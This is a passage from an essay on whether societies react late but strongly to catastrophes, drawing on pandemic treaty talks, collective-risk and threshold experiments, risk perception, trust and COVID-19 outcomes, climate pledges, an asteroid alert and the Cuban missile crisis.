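The annex was due at the World Health Assembly of May 2026 (WHO, 2025), but on 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time. Another round in September ended without consensus on basic matters such as which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given how much was at stake. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The United States had left WHO in January 2026.

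Governments can miss a deadline for reasons other than having forgotten the pandemic. Poorer countries are bargaining hard partly because they remember that rich ones bought most of the first vaccines. Treaties among almost 200 countries are also slow even in good conditions. Governments have already strengthened the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and the changes took effect in most countries in September 2025. But the negotiators would probably have settled faster in April 2020, when the harm from having no agreement was on the news every night.

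Spending is a better test, because a rich country can prepare without other countries' agreement. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning. Congress had approved trillions of dollars for the emergency of 2020 and 2021, but it did not fund this plan to prepare for the next one, which would have cost a small fraction of that sum. COVID-19 was still killing well over 1,000 Americans a day when the plan was proposed, so the refusal came too soon for forgetting to explain it. In August 2025 the American health department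 cancelled 22 projects to develop messenger RNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. This fits the MNM effect less closely than Congress's refusal does, because the department's leaders were not merely indifferent. They said that the technology did not work well enough against respiratory viruses.

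## How certainty and visibility change the reaction

Congress was far more willing to fund the response to the pandemic under way than preparation for the next one. One reason may be that a danger that has arrived is certain, and people can see the harm it does. Economists have studied the effect of certainty using games played for real money. Psychologists have studied which dangers frighten people and why a crowd may ignore an obvious one. Neither group set out to test the MNM effect.

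### Paying to avoid a probable loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected €120 by the end, its members kept the rest of their money. If it collected less, a random draw decided whether they lost everything they had left. The students knew the chance of losing, which was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for ten and 10 percent for ten.

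Five of the ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. A fair share of the target was €20, which left each student with €20. If nobody in a group paid, each student would keep an average of €4 at 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Refusing to pay was therefore sensible at 10 percent, but half the groups failed even when the loss was almost certain and paying was much the better choice. Most of these groups came close to the target. The students could not talk to one another, so they could not agree on who would make up the shortfall.

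So people responded to the probability of a loss, but not reliably. Nobody could lose more than €40, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a small chance of an enormous loss. MacAskill's reasoning implies that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify spending trillions.

### Not knowing how much is enough

The students in this experiment knew how much money would keep them safe. In many real dangers, nobody knows this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much that matters in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a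 number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

When a group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought so few that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth still had a 93 percent chance of suffering it. On average, these groups proposed to buy 166 chips but bought 77.

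Uncertainty about the target does more damage because it changes what one person's contribution achieves. Suppose the target is 150 and nine students have bought 15 chips each. The tenth student's 15 chips determine whether everyone suffers the loss. They cost €6, which is less than the smallest possible loss of €10, so buying them makes sense even if the exact loss is unknown. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns each student, but the chip costs €1. The ten students together gain €2 from it, so each would like somebody else to buy it.

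The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. A €1 chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if the range of possible targets is no wider than

loss / (cost of a chip − reward per chip) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150. The gain in the second column is calculated from the rules of the game.

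| Chips needed | Buyer's expected gain from one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. If so, they do not count as a replication.

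Not knowing the odds at all is a further difficulty. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the earlier experiments gave players a known range of equally likely values. Climate negotiators and epidemiologists rarely have such precise information. The paper also cites evidence that people who are unsure how much of a shared resource exists tend to overestimate it, and so take too much.

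In March 2020, hospital capacity was almost a known limit, because governments knew roughly how many intensive-care beds they had and modellers could estimate the week in which patients would fill them. Estimates of the virus's deadliness still varied widely, but this resembles uncertainty about the size of the loss, which did not weaken cooperation in the laboratory. The comparison is loose, because the virus killed people long before the beds ran out. Still, having a nearly known limit may help explain why British ministers acted within days of learning that their plan could overwhelm the hospitals, after weeks of doing little about a worst case with no predicted date.

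### A warning halfway through

An approaching danger usually becomes easier to measure, so uncertainty about the limit should shrink with time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether people who started with very little information would make up for a slow start once they knew more, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They used a version of the ten-round game in which groups of six had to collect an unknown amount between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that the amount was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

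The vaguer warning had little effect. After the more precise one, contributions jumped in the next round and then slowly declined. Seven of these ten groups collected at least $120, the middle of the range. Three of the ten groups that received no warning collected that much, as did nine of the ten that knew from the beginning that they needed exactly $120. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the precise warning collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22 out of $40.

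In a larger experiment with 750 people, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell told groups of five that they would need between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, a warning narrowed and raised the range, to between 135 and 165 tokens for some groups and between 145 and 155 for others. Both sets of groups gave much more in the second half, but only 28 percent of the first set and 36 percent of the second reached 150 tokens, compared with 64 percent of the groups that had known from the start that they needed exactly 150.

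Much as Martin would expect, these groups reacted strongly once the danger was clear, but they had little time left to catch up. The rules allowed a group to give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 60 before those rounds, about what the theory predicted, needed nearly the maximum from every player to reach 150. In the first of the two experiments, the surge also faded before the danger had passed.

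Uncertainty about the deadline may lead people to act earlier. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, 2020), players who didn't know when the game would end gave more in the early rounds, although some gave much more than others. People who know the deadline can put off paying until near the end, but they have a reason to start now if time might run out at any moment.

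These experiments all measure calculation and trust rather than fear, because the players read about the danger on a screen and could lose only a little money. The results are therefore better evidence about how governments bargain over a distant threat than about how people react when they think they may die soon.

### Dangers that frighten people

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. Two broad qualities explained much of the variation in the ratings. Slovic called the first dread, which is high when people cannot control a hazard, it could kill many people at once and its victims did not choose the risk. He called the second unknown risk, which is high when a hazard is new, people cannot see it, scientists do not understand it and the harm comes long after exposure.

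The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Whether they considered it unknown mattered much less. Experts' ratings of risk, by contrast, followed how many deaths a hazard caused in a typical year. Someone who relied only on expected deaths would therefore misjudge the public's reaction, and could either overestimate or underestimate it.

Slovic also noticed that an accident can alarm people far more than its death toll would suggest if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter rules for nuclear power. A near miss or a small disaster can provoke a reaction to a larger one that has not happened.

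COVID-19 rated highly on both qualities in the spring of 2020. The virus was new and invisible, it could kill many people, and one could catch it from a stranger in a shop. Climate change has some of the same features but frightens people less. Most people know of global warming from statistics about slow changes. In a 2006 article subtitled "Why global warming does not scare us (yet)", the psychologist Elke Weber argued that statistics rarely cause the worry that makes people act. She also warned that people can worry about only so much at a time, so more fear of one danger may leave less for another.

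#### Rare events that people have never experienced

Weber had helped to show that people treat a rare event differently when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. In an experiment that Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Weber and Ido Erev published in 2004, 100 students chose between simple gambles. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Half the students read these odds. The other half had to discover them by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, and seeing the result of each press.

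Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the small certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned by trying the options. The students in the second group typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven of those times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss, and will probably conclude that the option is safe.

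The result suggests that a clear description can make people cautious about a danger they have never experienced. But the students who read the odds had no experience that contradicted those odds, unlike most Europeans and Americans in January 2020, who had read about several frightening epidemics and suffered from none. They also knew about Wuhan mostly from numbers. By mid-March they had watched exhausted Italian doctors describe their wards on television, which was closer to direct experience.

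#### Does disgust help?

Martin's conjecture that evolved disgust strengthens the reaction to disease has some support. Natalie Shook and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans in March 2020 and found that those more easily disgusted by germs worried more about COVID-19 and took more precautions, though the survey cannot show that disgust caused the precautions. People feel disgust at things they can see or smell, such as sores, vomit and rotting food, but people with COVID-19 often looked well when they were most infectious. If disgust helped, it probably made people generally wary of crowds, door handles and coughing strangers.

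Slovic's ratings count against the other half of the conjecture, that new technological threats will provoke a weaker reaction. Nuclear power was among the most dreaded hazards in his studies, although humans did not evolve a fear of radiation, so people can evidently learn to dread a new technology. However, they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and no such pictures exist for a technology that has never hurt anyone.

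### A room filling with smoke

Even people who can see a danger may do nothing about it while everyone around them seems calm. One cause is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately has doubts but stays silent, and takes the others' silence as a sign that they have none.

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which smoke came through a wall vent while students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who glanced at the smoke and went on writing, only one student in ten reported it. In another eight groups, three ordinary students waited together, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups.

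If each student in these eight groups had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, 75 percent, somebody would have reported it in 98 percent of groups. Instead they coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their papers. Those who stayed later told the experimenters that they had thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or something else other than a fire. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the experiment in an argument about dangerous AI.

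*Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes Latané and Darley's work on another cause, the diffusion of responsibility, in which people leave it to someone else to help a victim. This fits the smoke experiment less well, since the students were in danger themselves. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of decades of such experiments and found that the presence of others discouraged people less when a situation was clearly dangerous. This agrees with Martin's claim that the reaction is late but strong. A group's silence can hold people back while they are unsure what they are looking at, but it has less influence once the danger is obvious.

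### How one person can change what everyone does

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models how such a silence ends. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for people deciding whether to wear a mask or cancel a party.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees this and joins in. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

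If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would join after seeing only one person act. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds, even though an observer would see a mass movement in one and a lone eccentric in the other.

A crowd can therefore pass from indifference to alarm without learning anything new about the danger. If one person becomes slightly bolder, or someone with a threshold of 0 moves to town, each person who acts can prompt others to act. A crowd can also remain passive even though everyone in it is eager to act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an example in which every member has a threshold of 1, so all of them would join the first person to act, but nobody will go first.

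Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. In Granovetter's model, people never act before their threshold is reached and always act afterwards. Macy and Evtushenko gave people a small chance of acting too early or too late, and found that the outcome became more predictable. In one version of their model, a person waiting for one more participant has a 45 percent chance of acting anyway at each step, so somebody soon fills the gap left by a missing person and the movement continues. If this is right, a population with good reason to be alarmed will usually become alarmed eventually, though it is still hard to predict when.

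#### "Don't panic"

Early messages about COVID-19 hid many people's private worries. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* points out that in February and March 2020 even experts who raised the alarm often did so in muted terms, apparently to avoid causing panic. It quotes the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who thought people had played down the risk to keep the public calm and that this had got out of control. He added that when the public did panic later, "it wasn't that bad".

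On 2 March the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, encouraged people to go on with their lives and get out on the town. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, while telling the public that it was under control. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play it down to avoid creating a panic. Such reassurance raises the number of people who must act before others will join them, and it makes anyone who acts early look foolish.

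In the United States, many people seem to have changed their minds on the evening of 11 March. Within a few hours, the president suspended most travel from Europe, the actor Tom Hanks announced that he had the virus, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season after a player tested positive. The player's test result revealed almost nothing about how dangerous the disease was, but everyone could see that a large business was giving up a lot of money because of it. Everyone also knew that others had seen this.

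Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues studied when the rich countries of the OECD adopted measures such as closing schools. They found that governments largely followed the lead of other countries, even though their epidemics and health systems differed. This is what one would expect if each government acted once the number of other countries acting reached some threshold.

Still, people were also getting new information in the spring of 2020. The number of deaths in Italy rose from 29 at the end of February to more than 800 by 11 March, and anybody could have become frightened just by following the news. The threshold model shows that a sudden change does not require new facts, but it cannot show how much of the change in March came from the facts and how much from people watching one another.

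### An asteroid with a published probability

Asteroids are a useful comparison because astronomers publish the probability of an impact years in advance. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. NASA's estimate of the chance passed 1 percent in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within a week, the estimate had fallen to 0.004 percent.

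Only astronomers' knowledge of the danger had changed. In a simplified picture, their measurements place the asteroid somewhere along a line on the day it passes, and the chance of impact is the share of that line the Earth covers. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the line is 1.27 million kilometres long, the chance is 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. If further measurements shorten it again and the Earth falls outside it, the chance drops to almost nothing. A false alarm will therefore often look worse just before it ends.

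Space agencies responded early and in proportion to the risk. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed to issue a warning for any object more than 10 metres across with at least a 1 percent chance of impact, and it issued one for this asteroid on 29 January. Astronomers obtained emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid's size. A space agency group that advises on missions to deflect asteroids decided it was too early to recommend one, and a few weeks later none was needed.

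The reaction to the asteroid was nothing like the MNM effect. Institutions reacted almost eight years ahead, to a probability far below the 19 percent that forecasters had given for a global pandemic in February 2020, and it didn't take public fear to prompt them. They could act this early because they had agreed in advance what probability would trigger a response, so nobody had to be the first to sound alarmed. But observing an asteroid costs little and doesn't upset voters, so the case doesn't show whether governments would have paid for a deflection mission if the chance of impact had stayed at 3 percent. Few other dangers also follow laws that let scientists calculate a probability that everyone accepts.

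### When people do not know how dangerous things are

People can react to a danger only if they know about it, and *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* points out that they may not know, even in countries where information flows fairly freely. At Chernobyl in 1986, the authorities did not evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat until about 36 hours after the reactor exploded. Its nearly 50,000 residents could not see or smell the radiation, and officials had not told them about it. Many spent that Saturday outdoors, and children went to school.

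Secrecy can hide a disaster from the government as well as from the public. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because they feared punishment for missing their targets. The economist Amartya Sen writes that at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. It went on taking grain from starving villages, and exported some of it. The villagers knew exactly how much danger they were in, but only the leaders could change the policy, and they did not know, or did not want to know, how bad things were.

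Danger can also lead people to look for the information they lack. In early March 2020, the American government was not publishing complete figures on how many people it had tested for the coronavirus. Journalists at *The Atlantic* and a group of volunteers began collecting the numbers from each state, and their COVID Tracking Project became one of the main sources of data on the American epidemic for the next year. They could do this because most states published some figures and nobody stopped the project from combining them.

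## Self-interest, free riding and social trust

People who know how serious a danger is may still do nothing, because protection is a burden and somebody else might take it on. A commenter on *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* suggests that COVID-19 happened not to pose this problem, because isolating oneself helped other people but "also happened to be a very selfishly effective intervention". The commenter concludes that nobody can rely on the MNM effect in disasters with a different structure. Martin admitted in the same discussion that the essay had not dealt with free riding.

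### When it pays to act alone

A purely selfish person will take a precaution, whatever anyone else does, if

risk × own loss × share of own risk removed > cost

Suppose a person has a 2 percent risk of losing 1,000 and would lose 10 by staying at home. If staying at home removes 80 percent of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 16, so the person stays at home. If the danger depends on what everybody does, one person staying at home might remove only 0.1 percent of the risk. That prevents an expected loss of only 0.02, so a selfish person will not stay at home.

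Greater danger changes the decision in the first case but not in the second. Staying at home becomes worthwhile once the risk passes 1.25 percent, so people will sooner or later do it as an epidemic grows. Even selfish people would therefore show something like the MNM effect. But a precaution that removes only 0.1 percent of the risk is worth just 1 to the person who takes it, even if disaster is certain, so each person still does better by leaving it to others.

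People lose when they all refuse to pay to reduce a shared risk. If 1,000 people each remove 0.1 percent of the risk, they remove all of it, and each gains 20 at a cost of 10. But each person could gain 19.98 without paying if the other 999 still paid.

### How selfish was the reaction in 2020?

Some of the evidence supports the comment. For example, young Danes were more reluctant than older ones to stay at home. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 1 in 10,000 infected people aged 25 and about 1 in 20 aged 75, so the same precaution was worth hundreds of times more to the older person.

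But people also seem to have thought of others. Jillian Jordan, Erez Yoeli and David Rand showed Americans different messages about COVID-19 and asked what precautions they intended to take. In mid-March 2020, a message about protecting the public worked better than one about protecting oneself, and in late April the two worked equally well. In both months, people's intentions depended more on how dangerous they thought the virus was to the public than to themselves. People don't always do what they intend, and many young people were protecting their own parents and grandparents rather than strangers. Still, self-interest probably explains only part of the reaction.

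The commenter also thought self-interest would explain why most governments did so little in January and February. This is less convincing, because a government that had bought tests and masks early would mainly have protected its own citizens. Voters' lack of interest in prevention explains the delay better.

### What governments can impose

A government can solve the problem of the 1,000 people by making everyone pay. Even selfish voters could support such a rule, since each gains 20 for a cost of 10. A government can therefore produce a strong reaction to a danger that individuals would never have tackled alone.

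In spring 2020, governments could impose lockdowns without waiting for their neighbours, because a lockdown mostly benefited the country that imposed it. The Danish lockdown protected Danes even though Sweden had none. When the benefit goes mostly to other countries, governments have a reason to free ride, and no higher authority can force them to contribute. The Omicron variant is a small example. Scientists in southern Africa reported it promptly in November 2021, which gave the rest of the world more time to prepare. Within days, many countries banned travellers from the region. After that, another government might hesitate to report a new variant so quickly.

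Governments have sometimes overcome free riding, as in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. Competing AI developers may face a similar problem, since a developer that paused alone might do little to reduce the overall danger.

### Climate change

Climate change does not meet the condition for individuals or for most countries. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, or about 7 tonnes per person, so nobody can noticeably reduce their own risk by emitting less. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports an estimate by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A country that produced 1 percent of those emissions and eliminated them for five years would therefore lower peak warming by about 0.001°C.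 Even if China, which produces more than a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases, stopped emitting, most global emissions would continue.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises UNEP's latest annual report, published on 21 October 2026, on how far these pledges fall short. UNEP no longer considers it possible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. In the best scenario it assessed, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines. Emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Current pledges, even if fully kept, would cut them by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year. Even staying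 below 2°C would require 6 billion tonnes of cuts beyond current pledges.

Many governments are not on course to meet even these pledges. UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. The gap between policies and pledges seems to have narrowed since UNEP's previous report, but mainly because it stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told reporters, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

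Free riding would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that conflicts within countries explain climate policy better, since some industries and workers lose from cutting emissions and others gain. When the United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, no other country followed, although governments that were cutting emissions only because others did had less reason to stay. President Trump, who withdrew the country both times, has called climate change a hoax. A government that denies the danger would not cut emissions even if it received all the benefit, so its inaction is not evidence of free riding.

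The cost side of the condition has improved much more than the politics. UNEP says that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Where a solar farm produces electricity more cheaply than a coal plant, a country gains by building the solar farm whatever other countries do. Schubert would call the forecasters' mistake sleepwalk bias, but solar panels became cheap through decades of research, subsidies and manufacturing experience, not through a late reaction.

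If governments react late but strongly to climate change, they may choose a measure that one country can carry out alone. By some estimates, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year. A large country suffering badly from heat might decide that the benefit to itself was worth the money. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. Unlike a free rider, who does too little, a free driver may do too much and impose the side effects on everyone else.

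### How trust could help

Trust can matter because many people will do their part as long as others do theirs, although it does not change what a selfish person gains by acting alone. In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published in 2001, 44 students decided how much to put into a common pot for each amount that the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, while about 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others gave. In an epidemic, people of the first type will stay at home if they trust their neighbours to do the same.

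People might also stay at home because the government asks them to, which requires trust in government. Martin's argument for trust is different, because he expects people in high-trust societies to agree more easily on how dangerous things are. Surveys usually measure trust in other people or in government, so most studies test Martin's conclusion but not his reason for it.

### Trust and infections across countries

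In the largest comparison, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people in each of 177 countries had caught the virus by the end of September 2021. They adjusted these figures for things governments can't easily change, such as altitude, income, population density and the seasons, then tested 28 features of the countries, one at a time, to see which went with fewer infections. Because some of the 28 would probably appear to matter by chance, they required much stronger statistical evidence than usual.

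Trust predicted how many infections countries had, but official scores of pandemic preparedness did not. If the link is causal, there would have been 40 percent fewer infections worldwide (95 percent uncertainty interval 24 to 51 percent) if trust in other people had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark. The same change in trust in government would have reduced infections by 13 percent (6 to 18 percent). Neither kind of trust was related to the share of infected people who died, so any lives that trust saved were saved by preventing infections.

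The study gives less support to the claim that trust makes the reaction stronger. Bollyky and colleagues used phone data to find the largest drop in people's movements in each country. They report that this drop was larger in less corrupt countries, but report no such link for either kind of trust. Trusting countries vaccinated more people, at least among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get. But they already had fewer infections by mid-October 2020, before vaccines were available. If trust was the cause, it must have worked another way, perhaps by making people quicker to react, more careful when they went out, or more willing to keep taking precautions.

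Distrust may not have caused the higher infection rates. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and testing one feature at a time cannot separate their effects. Bollyky and colleagues call their work exploratory and say that it was not designed to find causes. Their analysis left about 60 percent of the variation in infections unexplained. The pattern can also be misleading for individual countries. In the World Values Survey, more than six in ten Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than three in ten in Vietnam. Yet both countries had very few infections until well into 2021, and their governments could enforce strict quarantines.

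Trust may affect how completely countries record infections as well as how many occur. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with more trust had more complete data, perhaps because trusting people are more willing to get tested. Trust in health workers predicted this, but trust in government did not. More complete records would make trusting countries appear to have more infections, which could hide a benefit of trust rather than create a false one. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for missing infections but had to rely heavily on models for many countries.

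Comparing places within one country removes some of these difficulties. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found that higher trust was associated with fewer deaths from COVID-19, though inequality may still partly explain this.

### Trust and movement in European regions

*Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) examined the first weeks of the reaction more directly. It combined Google's phone data with a 2016 survey in which Europeans rated their trust in politicians from 0 to 10. The combined data covered 233 regions in 19 countries, which the paper divided into high-trust and low-trust groups.

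Until mid-March, people in high-trust and lower-trust regions moved around about equally. When the lockdowns began, visits to shops, restaurants and similar places fell by an average of about 35 points on an index where 100 was normal. They fell by about 5 points more in high-trust regions, a drop 14 to 16 percent larger. A permanent difference between the two groups, such as a quieter way of life, cannot easily explain this gap, because they had behaved alike before the lockdowns.

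Trust in politicians made no difference to visits to grocery shops and pharmacies, which people needed and most governments allowed. Trust mattered more where the rules were stricter. This suggests that it mainly made people more willing to follow orders. If people had stayed at home only to protect themselves, there would be less reason to expect their opinion of politicians to matter.

Bargain and Aminjonov estimate that one standard deviation more trust would have slowed the growth in deaths by 6.5 percent, which would have meant about 10,000 fewer deaths in Europe by mid-April, when the toll was around 90,000. The figure is rough because it combines their estimate of how trust affected movement with a separate estimate of how movement affected deaths. High-trust regions may also have had more people in office jobs that they could do from home. The study allowed for unemployment and population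 density, but not for the share of people in such jobs.

### When trust weakens or delays the reaction

Distrust can also make people careful. Someone who thinks the government is hiding the danger, or that hospitals will not cope, has more reason to stay at home. Bargain and Aminjonov looked for this effect but found no sign that people in low-trust regions moved less when the rules were weak. *Ask not what your country can do for you* (2023), however, found that early in the pandemic, Europeans whose trust in institutions had fallen because of the 2007–08 financial crisis cut their movements more than other people did.

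The advantage of distrust may not last. *How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance* (2020) followed 621 regions in 38 countries from February to June 2020. Where people had little confidence in their health care, they began to stay at home sooner but also stopped sooner. If this is right, trust makes the MNM reaction start later but last longer.

Trust in other people can have a similar drawback. *Coronagraben in Switzerland* reports that movement during the Swiss lockdown fell by 7 percentage points less in cantons where people trusted one another more. This is probably because people who expect strangers to keep their distance and wash their hands see less danger in going out. If they are right, going out more would not necessarily lead to more infections.

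Governments may also rely on trust instead of acting. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early research review, reports that people who trusted their government tended to see less risk from the virus. It also describes the view that some countries with high trust acted later or more mildly because their governments left more to individual responsibility. Sweden fits this view, but Denmark, where trust is similarly high, locked down early. Trust may therefore strengthen whatever response the authorities choose, including a slow one.

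### Agreement about facts

The same review cites an American study in which higher social trust was associated with less compliance in counties where most people opposed the measures. People who trust those around them may adopt their views, accurate or not. A divided country can therefore contain several groups whose members trust one another and disagree with outsiders.

Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between infections and the share of people who said they trusted science "a lot". This is the closest their study comes to testing Martin's reason, but the test is indirect, because people can trust science in general and still disagree about a particular virus.

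American television provided a better test. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) compared the audiences of Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, who presented the two most popular shows on the conservative channel Fox News. Carlson warned about the virus from early February, while Hannity dismissed the danger until the end of the month and changed his position gradually. In a survey, Carlson's viewers reported changing their behaviour earlier than other Fox viewers, and Hannity's reported changing theirs later. In the first months of the epidemic, counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths.

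## Whether other disasters averted late show the same pattern

Martin believes the same reaction has helped prevent nuclear war. According to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, nuclear war has nearly started so many times that people cannot have been lucky every time, so something must tend to stop it at the last moment. If this is right, the MNM effect has already helped avert a far worse disaster than COVID-19.

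### Who stopped a nuclear war?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered bombing the sites but chose a naval blockade. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, reports that Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even.

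The two governments behaved much as Martin would expect. Both leaders took great risks at first, then made embarrassing concessions once war seemed close. The governments set up a direct communications line in 1963, but their caution did not last, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 30,000 in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986.

Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control everything their forces did. On 27 October American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with Moscow for days. *Nuclear close calls* describes how the Americans dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, and the captain mistook them for real ones. Fearing war had begun, he ordered the use of a 10-kiloton nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it, though witnesses disagreed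 about how close the captain came to firing.

The captain presumably wanted to live as much as Arkhipov did. An aversion to death can make a nuclear crisis worse, because people who fear an enemy may decide to shoot first. In a pandemic, fear of the virus leads people to stay at home, which makes others safer too.

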